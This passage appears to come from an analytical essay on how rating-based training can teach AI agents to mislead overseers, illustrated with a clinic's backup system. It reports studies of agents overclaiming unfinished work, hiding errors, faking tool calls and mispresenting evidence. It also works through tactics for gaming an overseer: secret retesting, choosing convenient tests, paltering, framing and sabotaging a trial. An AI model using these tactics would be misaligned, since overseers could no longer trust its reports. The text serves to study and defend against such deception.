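where w is 0 if the hint is worthless and 1 if it reveals her figure exactly.

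In the clinic, suppose the agent expects a server failure to cause a 10-hour outage, while the manager believes it would last 6 hours. She can't check the forecast, so she rates it at 10 minus its distance in hours from her own belief. An honest forecast of 10 hours would get 10 − 4 = 6 points, while a forecast of 6 hours would get the full 10. If the agent had only a vague hint of her opinion (w = 1/2), its best forecast would be 8 hours. But an agent that has read two years of her messages will often know what she thinks, so its w is close to 1.

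She then plans for a 6-hour outage and prints enough paper forms for an afternoon. She is also more confident than before because the agent seems to have confirmed her estimate, although it only repeated her opinion and gave her no new information.

In Prendergast's model, workers conform because of the same reward that is supposed to make them work. A firm may therefore do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. A similar trade-off could apply to an AI. If its rating doesn't depend on the forecast, training gives it no reason to shift its forecast toward the manager's estimate, but also no reason to examine the server logs before it answers.

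Prendergast's trade-off is not inevitable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports, though a busy manager's rating from 0 to 10 is far from such a contract. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe the opposite distortion. If only the adviser knows how good his information is, he may defy his boss to look able. An agent could learn to do this with a manager who is impressed by confident disagreement, so an agent that often contradicts her is not necessarily honest.

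### Separate raters, later ratings and scoring rules

The most direct remedy is to have an outside technician, rather than the manager, rate the agent's advice to the manager. Changing the manager's mind then doesn't improve the agent's rating unless it also impresses the technician. This helps most if the technician has information of her own, such as the server logs or the result of a trial restore. If she reads only the agent's message, the agent can learn what she believes and make its advice agree with that.

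The technician also needs some independence from the manager. If the manager checks the technician's ratings against her own opinion, the technician has a reason to agree with her, and the agent's rating again depends on what she thinks. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, a study of bosses who favour certain workers, Prendergast and Topel (1993) list the creation of yes men among the problems with monitoring supervisors' decisions directly. They expect firms to prefer indirect measures, such as making pay less sensitive to performance.

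Another remedy is for the manager to rate the outage forecast after an outage, when she can judge it by the outage's actual length instead of her earlier belief. If the outage lasts 10 hours, the honest forecast earns 10 points and the conforming one 6, the reverse of what they earned before. The agent does best by naming the middle of the range it expects, which is close to what she wants to know. But a serious outage may not happen for years, though a planned drill can provide an answer sooner. Rating after the event also brings new risks if the agent can affect what she sees of the results.

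Waiting may also fail to undo a good impression. At the end of the DISARM experiment, Smith and colleagues told everyone the agent's hidden aim and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who had talked to the agent without warnings still rated its advice higher than people who had seen warnings during the conversation.

When the advice includes a probability, the manager can replace her judgement with a proper scoring rule. This is a formula under which a forecaster expects the highest score by stating the probability it really believes. A common one is based on the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade weather forecasts:

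score = 1 − (p − outcome)²,

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an agent that really believes the probability is q, the expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the probability the agent reports, and it is zero when p equals q. Suppose the agent thinks a local supplier has a 50% chance of restoring the clinic's records within four hours. Its expected score is 0.75 if it reports 50% and 0.59 if it reports 10%. The manager's opinion doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent gains no advantage by agreeing with her.

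This works only if the manager finds out what happened, and the agent's advice can determine whether she does. Suppose a national supplier has a 20% chance of meeting the same deadline. The manager will hire the supplier with the better forecast. She will score only that forecast, because she will never see how the other supplier would have done.

| Forecasts | Supplier hired | Agent's expected score | Clinic's real chance |
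|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: local 50%, national 20% | Local | 0.75 | 50% |
| False: local 10%, national 20% | National | 0.84 | 20% |

The agent isn't penalized for lying about the local supplier, because nobody tests that claim. It gains because the national supplier's failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. The clinic ends up with the worse supplier, even though the only forecast that gets tested is truthful.

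One solution is for the manager to choose partly at random, hiring the supplier with the better forecast with 90% probability and the other with 10%. She then divides the agent's score by the probability of the choice she made. On average, the agent earns the sum of its scores for both forecasts, which is 1.59 if it is honest and 1.43 if it lies about the local supplier. But one time in ten the clinic knowingly takes the worse option, which few managers would accept for patient records. If she can arrange a trial restore with both suppliers, it gives the agent the same incentive without that risk.

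Even then, the agent should not run the trial. After forecasting a 20% chance that the national supplier's restore would succeed, it could make the restore fail and raise its score from an expected 0.84 to a certain 0.96. The clinic's agent both advises on the backup and runs it, so the manager would need someone else to carry out the trial.

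## Making poor work look good

In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, a mechanical claw learned to place itself between the camera and an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person judged the claw by comparing pairs of short video clips and picking the one that came closer to the goal. *AI Finds A Way* traces the failure to the single camera angle. From one angle, a claw around an object and a claw in front of it can look the same, and putting the claw in front is much easier to learn.

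The designers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so the evaluators could easily judge depth. The fix was simple because the designers had worked out what the evaluators couldn't see. The clinic's manager is worse off because she doesn't know what the green tick on her backup screen leaves out.

### Rating what the overseer infers

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general account of the problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent sees everything that happens, but the overseer sees only part of it. She works out what could have happened and how likely each possibility is, then rates the action by its average value over the possibilities.

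Suppose the backup log ends with "finished" and lists no errors. The manager thinks there is an 80% chance that every file copied, which would be worth 10, and a 20% chance that some files failed without leaving a trace, which would be worth 5. She rates the backup at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, whatever really happened. If every file copied, her rating is one point too low. If some failed, it is four points too high. Lang and colleagues define two errors accordingly:

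overestimation error = rating − true value, or 0 if that is negative

underestimation error = true value − rating, or 0 if that is negative.

The true value here is the informed rating. The overseer's values stay fixed in this model, so the two errors are the positive and negative sides of the approval gap. Over many actions,

average rating = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

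Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as if the overseer had seen everything, so it favours the behaviour with the highest average rating. If that behaviour is not the best one, it has a higher rating but a lower true value than the best one, so the overseer must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when overestimation and the rating both rise, and overjustification when underestimation and the true value both fall. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, provided that what the overseer sees is fully determined by what happened.

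Both can happen in the clinic:

| Case | What the agent does | True value | Rating | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before inflation | Recopies failed files and logs every error | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After inflation | Leaves failed files alone and logs no errors | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Before overjustification | Tests the backups every night without reporting it | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
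| After overjustification | Tests less and writes a long daily report | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With inflation, the backups get worse by a point while the rating rises by two, because the manager assumes that a log without errors means a backup without errors. With overjustification, she at first has no sign that anything happens at night, so the agent gives up some of its testing to write reports. The reports are entirely true and her rating becomes exactly right, but the clinic's backup is worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

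Overjustification closes the approval gap rather than widening it, so in that sense it isn't manipulation. But it comes from the same incentive, and a developer who checked only whether the ratings were accurate would count it as progress.

Lang and colleagues produced both failures in small simulations of an agent that installs software while the overseer reads a log. When the simulated overseer was too ready to trust a log with no errors, training favoured hiding the errors. When she doubted that silence meant success, training favoured filling the log with unwanted details. A more suspicious overseer is therefore harder to deceive but more likely to reward needless reports.

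### When a better model of the overseer helps

A developer who knows what the overseer can see need not take her ratings at face value. The manager's 9 for the clean log is really a statement about a mixture:

0.8 × F + 0.2 × P = 9,

where F is the value of a full copy and P the value of a partial one. Her actual values, F = 10 and P = 5, fit this equation. But so do F = 9 and P = 9, which would mean that she doesn't mind a partial copy at all. A different log can settle the matter. If a warning line makes her think that a full copy is only 40% likely, she will rate that log at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and only F = 10 and P = 5 fit both ratings.

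Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited ratings and perfect knowledge of the overseer's beliefs, an algorithm can recover her values only if no other set of values would have produced the same choices. Adding the same constant to every value makes no difference, since it doesn't change which behaviour is best. They call whatever remains undetermined the "ambiguity".

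Lang and colleagues gave the algorithm the overseer's beliefs in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour. This led to the best behaviour in three of them, although they attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the overseer whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the algorithm could not learn from her ratings how much she minded the suppression, and the agent kept hiding errors.

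Small mistakes about the overseer's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about her values when there is no ambiguity. If there is ambiguity, even a better model of her can produce worse behavior than ordinary RLHF, because some of the values that fit her ratings may favor that behavior. The method also requires a developer to know what a person would conclude from every possible log, but people draw different conclusions, and on complex tasks they don't form a belief about every detail. Lang and colleagues mention the less demanding option of combining many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view.

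Their model assumes that what the overseer sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent tells her. This is an important limitation, because much of what people see of a current agent's work is a report that the agent wrote.

### How often agents claim work they have not done

Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant that learned to announce bookings it had never made, but only after simulated users rewarded it during training. Commercial agents in 2026 make similar false claims outside such experiments.

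*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. The tasks were feasible, and the instructions put no pressure on the models to claim success. The researchers then compared each final report with a record of what the model had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as looked at if the model had seen a single line of it.

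Even so, the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. The table gives results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Looked at every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
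|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it did not mention most of the gaps in its work. A test that counted only false statements would make it look much more honest than it was.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a fault that a reviewer could find only by reading several files together. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that had looked at every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew not to rely on it.

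In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers required agents to split the work with subagents (helper agents). This raised the share of runs that covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of connected files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to agents' work in general. The count of unread files was mechanical, but an AI model judged what each report claimed.

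Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, instead gave eleven models 200 tasks made impossible by obstacles such as a broken file reader or a missing document. When the agent could not open the file it needed, the share of answers that did not report the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In another set of tasks, the researchers put a readable file with a similar name beside the unreadable one, and GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without reporting the problem in 90% of cases. Some of the tasks required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer. The researchers found that strict formats made concealment more common, perhaps because they leave no obvious place to report a problem. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

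The rate is lower in real work, but still substantial. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Some of these claims were about technical explanations rather than success, so the rate of false success claims alone must be lower. The sessions also came from early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs.

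In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of those claims described real work. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different place than the user had asked.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covered 20,574 coding sessions, Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the problems that developers visibly corrected. Counting only these corrections would understate the problem, because developers don't correct false reports they believe.

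Developers publish some rates of their own in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's card gives Fable 5 a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Both figures can be right because the tasks differ, but a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

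Newer models are not always more honest. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

### Why training might produce false claims

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which requires an agent to plan a deception. One is that the people or models grading the agent during training rewarded convincing reports without checking the work. Training would then discourage candour, as it did with the clinic's reports on failed backups. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, whose graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

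The alternative explanation works even if every grade was correct. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always finished what it reported, then doing the work and claiming to have done it earned the same reward every time, so training could not favour one over the other. The difference would appear only later, on long and tedious tasks where doing the work takes far more effort than claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

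To correct o3, OpenAI trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. In its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted in R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges instances of "fabricating research results". This suggests that learning to admit failure on an impossible task may not teach a model to admit that it stopped early on a possible one. The remedy may still have helped, since there is no comparison with the same models trained without it.

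*DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral instructions with instructions that pressed agents to report success, and found more deception under pressure in all three kinds of task. In one case, the agent was told it would be penalized for honestly reporting that the code was unchanged. It understood the defect but overstated how much of the repair it had completed, so misunderstanding cannot explain its report.

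### What independent records can correct

Records of what an agent did can expose many false claims in its reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the commands and results that came before it. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers judged the claims from the same records, so these scores measure agreement with a careful human reading of the records and don't account for errors that the records don't show.

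Records are most useful for checking whether an agent opened a file or ran a command. They often don't show whether the work achieved its purpose. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent tested a software plugin against a stand-in for the real service, and the test passed. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The record of the test was accurate, but the test had not covered what the agent promised. Yang and colleagues also left 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified because the records did not show the state of the work.

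At the clinic, a log could show that the agent copied 40,000 files when it had claimed 50,000, but only a trial restore could show whether the files open. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because agents can falsify records as well as reports. Smyth and colleagues note that after OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

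Good records can also reduce overjustification. If the manager can look up the nightly restore tests, the agent has less to gain from spending time on a daily report. But the records can affect her rating only if she knows the tests exist and has time to look.

Using the records in training is harder than using them to check a finished report. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to make the false claims it misses. If the score depended only on avoiding false claims, the safest report would claim very little, even with a perfect detector. The clinic's agent could then get full marks for honesty by leaving the failed backup out of its report. Yang and colleagues propose testing whether a scoring method can distinguish accurate reports from both overcautious and exaggerated ones.

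## Choosing what to disclose and what to leave out

A report can leave out a failed backup and contain no false claims, so an overseer who checks every claim can still be misled. Suppose the clinic's manager wants an outside supplier to keep a copy of her data. The agent investigates a supplier and earns a high rating if she approves the supplier. She can check that everything the agent tells her is true, but the agent chooses which facts about the supplier she sees. Economists have studied this situation for decades, usually with a salesman or a prosecutor in place of the agent.

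### When silence counts as bad news

Under some conditions, the agent gains nothing by withholding facts. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves this for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

Suppose the manager knows that the agent has tested a supplier and has its score, which is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If the agent never showed the score, she would rate the supplier at the average, 6. But an agent with an 8 or a 10 would do better by showing it, so she can rule those scores out when the agent is silent. She then rates the supplier at 4, the average of the remaining scores, which gives an agent with a 6 a reason to show it too.

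| Scores that silence could hide | Her rating of silence | Scores worth showing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 and 10 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | None |

The overseer ends up treating a missing supplier score as the worst possible score, so she learns the truth in every case. Economists call this unraveling. The agent doesn't have to understand the reasoning, because if she marks down every supplier that comes without a score, training will reinforce reports that include one.

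The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent cannot fake a score, and showing a fact takes it no effort or resources. The manager knows that the agent wants her approval, and she is suspicious enough to assume the worst. She also knows what the agent could have shown her, and she has time to take in what it does show. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

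An overseer of a capable AI can rarely verify that. The agent may have read thousands of pages about the supplier overnight, and she can't tell a fact it left out from a fact it never found. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, but the agent has one only half the time. If it hides every score below some cut-off t, the average quality behind its silence is

(0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × t/10 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/10).

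The first term in the numerator covers the suppliers without a score, whose average is 5, and the second covers those with a hidden score, whose average is t/2. The agent is indifferent between showing and hiding a score of t when the combined average equals t, which happens at about 4.1, so a supplier that scored 1 gets a rating of 4.1. Her ratings are still right on average, because she underrates the untested suppliers enough to offset overrating those with hidden scores, but the agent can hide the worst suppliers among the untested ones. Even if the agent had scores for nine suppliers out of ten, it could still hide every score below about 2.4.

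A buyer's lack of time also weakens the result. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows how many facts the salesman had to choose from can take this selection into account. Milgrom left open the case in which she can't verify the number.

People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with a simple disclosure game. Senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The clinic's manager gets very little feedback, because she discovers a hidden fault only when she needs the backup.

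### How a chosen test can persuade a perfect reasoner

An agent can gain even if it must report everything it finds, as long as it chooses what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who decides which investigation to run and must by law report its full outcome to a judge. The paper's numbers also apply to the clinic.

Suppose a supplier has a 30% chance of being sound, meaning it could restore all the clinic's records. The manager approves a supplier if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The agent picks a test, and the manager knows exactly how the test works and sees the result. With no test, she turns every supplier down. If the agent has the supplier restore everything, she learns whether it is sound and approves 30% of the time.

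The agent could instead ask for a small sample of files, which every sound supplier can restore and an unsound one can restore with probability x. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence,

probability that a supplier is sound after a pass = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x).

This stays at 0.5 or above as long as x is no more than 3/7. Her approval rate is then 0.3 + 0.7x, so the agent does best with x = 3/7, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

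| Test | Unsound suppliers that pass | Her belief after a pass | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% | 70% |
| Full restore | None | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| Best sample for the agent | 3 in 7 | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| Easier sample | 1 in 2 | 0.46 | 0% | 70% |

She knows that 70% of suppliers are unsound, yet she approves 60% of all suppliers without making an error in reasoning. Correct reasoning requires only that her estimates of the probability that a supplier is sound average out to the 0.3 she started with. Under the agent's best sample, her estimate is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3. The agent loses nothing by showing her the failures, because she would have turned those suppliers down anyway. The sample doesn't improve her decisions either, since she is correct 70% of the time, as she would have been by refusing everyone.

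The agent gains because her decision jumps from no to yes when her probability that the supplier is sound reaches 0.5. If she instead gave 10 points times that probability, the agent's average rating would be 3 under every test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the agent would want to reveal everything if its reward rose faster and faster with her confidence. For example, if she gave 10 points times the square of the probability, the full restore would earn 3 points on average, the sample 1.5 and no test 0.9. A thumbs-up button has the same kind of jump as her yes-or-no decision, so an agent rated that way can gain by choosing a convenient test.

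### Showing only the tests that passed

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the agent can't conceal the results it gets. An agent that can conceal results may repeat a test until it has enough passes to show.

Take the easier sample from the table, which an unsound supplier passes half the time. One pass raises the manager's belief from 0.3 to only 0.46, so she asks for two, which would raise it to 0.63. Without telling her, the agent runs the test five times and shows her two passes if it has them. The chance that an unsound supplier passes at least once in five tests is

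1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.97,

and the chance that it passes at least twice is about 0.81. Every sound supplier passes all five. She therefore approves about 87% of suppliers, well above the 60% that is the most an agent could get from a manager who understood the evidence. Only 35% of the suppliers she approves are sound, though she believes the figure is 63%.

If the overseer had known there were five tests, seeing only two passes would have proved to her that the supplier was unsound, because a sound supplier would have given the agent five passes to show. The number of tests matters more to her than the details of the two results she sees. An agent can also hide that number unintentionally. If it habitually retries a failed restore until it works and then reports only the successful run, it gives her the same misleading evidence.

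### True statements that mislead

When she asks a direct question, the agent can answer with a true statement that suggests the wrong conclusion. If she asks whether the supplier has ever lost a customer's data, it might reply that the supplier passes its security audit every year. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering. The burglary remark about the off-site supplier worked the same way, whether or not it counts as manipulation. Paltering can work better than silence because the reply sounds like an answer, so she has less reason to ask again.

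Rogers and colleagues tested the effect of paltering on 80 students who played the sellers of a piece of land. The land was worth at most $52 million for housing but more than $60 million for commercial use, which the buyer secretly planned. The researchers coached an actor to play the buyer. When a seller asked about the plan, the actor told the truth, lied, or gave a palter such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

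| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average price they would accept | Trust before the truth came out (1–7) | Honesty rating afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64m | 4.67 | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46m | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23m | 4.82 | 2.32 |

The palter (a true but misleading statement) deceived people almost as well as the lie did. Before the truth came out, the differences in trust were too small to be statistically reliable, so a rating at the end of the conversation would not have distinguished the honest buyers from the others. The ratings did so only after the sellers learned the plan.

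The sample was small, and data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca Gino, have been questioned. Three of her co-authors state in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data, that she took no part in collecting data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know whether she did.

Training on ratings can make language models palter (mislead with true statements) more harmfully. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that had information about a product's features, while the customer could see only its price. It estimates that RLHF nearly doubled the harm paltering did to users, from −0.49 to −0.89 on its measure. RLHF also encouraged plain falsehoods. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. The model's estimates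 of what was true changed much less than its claims, so it seems to have stopped reporting those estimates.

These models were small, and an AI judge decided which answers counted as paltering. Liang and colleagues compared the judge's labels for paltering and three other kinds of empty or misleading talk with those of human volunteers. The judge matched the majority of volunteers in 70% to 90% of cases, but the volunteers often disagreed with each other.

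*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives an example of a model using selected evidence to support a wrong answer. Both before and after RLHF, the model answered a question about a story incorrectly and backed its answer with fragments of the text. The fragments were real, but after RLHF the model chose them better, and its selection misled the human evaluators into concluding that it had given "the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct."

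In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory into a game between models. One model argued for a claim from a collection of human debates, and another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave its opinion after reading the argument. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 moved that opinion further and adapted what they disclosed as the conversation went on. Cheng and You then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the change in opinion as its reward. It learned to shift opinion about as much as much larger models did, and its skill carried over to other listeners.

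As with Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models, the reward did not depend on the method the sender used to change the listener's opinion, so the result is weak evidence about selective disclosure in particular. The models also didn't try to persuade people. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review the listener's decisions and found that its changes of opinion were broadly reasonable.

Cheng and You also describe a theoretical case in which the sender gains by timing its disclosures. Suppose the clinic's old drive will begin to fail at some unknown moment, and the agent earns approval for as long as the manager keeps it. She grows more suspicious as the drive ages. The agent does best if it reveals nothing until she is about to replace the drive, and from then on reveals a failure only some of the time. Because the agent might have reported a failure, its silence then reassures her a little,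 enough that she keeps the drive longer.

### Logs, fixed tests and an opponent

A complete log of the agent's work would let the manager check whether it has reported everything it knows. If the log shows five tests and the report mentions two, she can ask about the other three. Researchers need a similar record to measure omissions. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents under pressure, an AI judge lists the important facts that an agent demonstrably knew, and when it knew them, before deciding whether its report was deceptive. A report such as "Eight files were imported; two failed" counts as honest. The judge labels a report as selective omission only if it leaves out something important that the user requested. This standard gives less protection to a manager who doesn't know what to request.

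A log can't show the overseer the results of tests that the agent never ran. The sample that 3 in 7 unsound suppliers pass would appear in the log as a single, fully reported test. Logging can even give the agent a reason not to test. If 60% of suppliers were sound, the overseer would approve them without any test, so a logged test could only reduce the number of approvals.

She also can't read the whole log. If the agent summarises it, the agent is again choosing which facts she sees, so the summary has to come from someone who gains nothing from her approval. That summary will still leave things out, which can help her. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, show that people can benefit when firms or campaigners tailor what they disclose to the audience's preferences. Whether people do benefit depends partly on how much the senders compete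 and how wary the audience is.

Fixing the tests in advance deals with more of the problem. Before the agent starts, an outside technician could require each supplier to restore all the records twice, with both results going straight to the manager. The agent then could not choose a convenient sample or repeat the test in secret. The technician has to write the plan, because the agent could write a convenient sample into it. A fixed plan also covers only the faults the technician thought of. If it tests whether a supplier can restore the records but not how long that takes, the agent can propose a supplier that needs three weeks.

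If the manager can't control the test, she can raise her standard. An agent that chooses its test freely can win approval at a rate of at most 0.3 divided by the probability of soundness she requires. Raising that requirement from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the maximum rate from 60% to 33%, and the agent's best test then passes one in 21 unsound suppliers. She would decide correctly about 97% of the time. But she would have to reject a supplier that is 80% likely to be sound, even though approving it would be the better choice in that case. If the only available tests are imperfect, she may end up with no supplier.

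Another remedy is to have a second informed party argue against the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition brings out all the relevant facts. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both what is at issue and what the parties want, she may not need competition. If she lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a later paper on competition, Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure, which is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

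The clinic could meet that condition with a second agent that earns its reward when the manager turns a supplier down. If a supplier failed three tests out of five, the second agent would show her the failures. If it passed all five, the first agent would show her the passes. She wouldn't need to know how many tests there were, so this remedy is attractive for an overseer who knows less than the agents.

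The second agent needs access to everything the first one found, so the clinic still needs the log. The second agent can also mislead with true statements. It might mention the burglary without saying that the backups were untouched, and the first agent would then need a chance to add that. A busy manager may stop reading before the reply.

The agents' interests may also stop being opposed. Once the manager has signed a contract, she may not want to hear that the supplier was a poor choice. If she rates both agents, both may get higher ratings by not telling her. The clinic could avoid this by having the technician reward the second agent for each fault that a trial restore confirms, whatever the manager thinks of the news.

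## Framing the action and choosing the options

Even when a complete log and a fixed test give the clinic's manager the facts about a backup plan, the agent can still influence how she rates it. It can describe the plan in a flattering way, which is framing. Or, without changing the description, it can choose which other plans she sees beside it, which is control of the menu.

### One plan, two descriptions

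In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a guaranteed result, and the other was a gamble with the same result on average. One group of 152 read about the lives each programme would save, and another group of 155 read about the deaths it would allow.

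| What the students read | Chose the certain result | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Save 200 people, or take a 1 in 3 chance of saving all 600 | 72% | 28% |
| Let 400 people die, or take a 1 in 3 chance that nobody dies | 22% | 78% |

The two descriptions are equivalent, because saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for the reversal is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so the gamble looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so the gamble looks better than accepting 400 deaths for certain. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

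The clinic is certain to pay a yearly fee for an off-site copy, but it might never pay anything beyond the purchase price for a cheap drive. The agent should call the fee a certain loss if it wants approval for the drive, and talk about the records the off-site copy is certain to save if it wants approval for the copy.

A true description can also make partial protection sound complete. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as effective in half of all cases. Similarly, the drive in the clinic's cupboard can be described as "complete protection against a broken computer", though it offers none against fire.

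An agent can also frame a decision by splitting it into separate choices. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on the same page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most of them (73%) picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

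The clinic's agent could ask on Monday whether to save money by keeping one copy of the records instead of two. On Thursday it could ask whether to save more by testing the copy once a year instead of once a month. The manager might reasonably approve either change alone, but together they leave her with a single copy that nobody tests for months at a time.

No description is perfectly neutral, so the agent can't avoid framing. A fair baseline is the rating the manager would give after reading both descriptions. But that rating might still depend on which one she read last, in which case she has no settled informed rating and it's unclear what the agent's wording has distorted.

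### Proposals the overseer can only take or leave

The simplest menu has one option. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget to voters. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level usually set in advance by law. Only the official may make a proposal, and he wants the largest budget he can get.

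To take an invented case, suppose a single overseer decides, her ideal spending is 50 and the fallback is 20. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she will accept anything up to 80, because 80 and 20 are both 30 away from her ideal. As long as the fallback is below her ideal,

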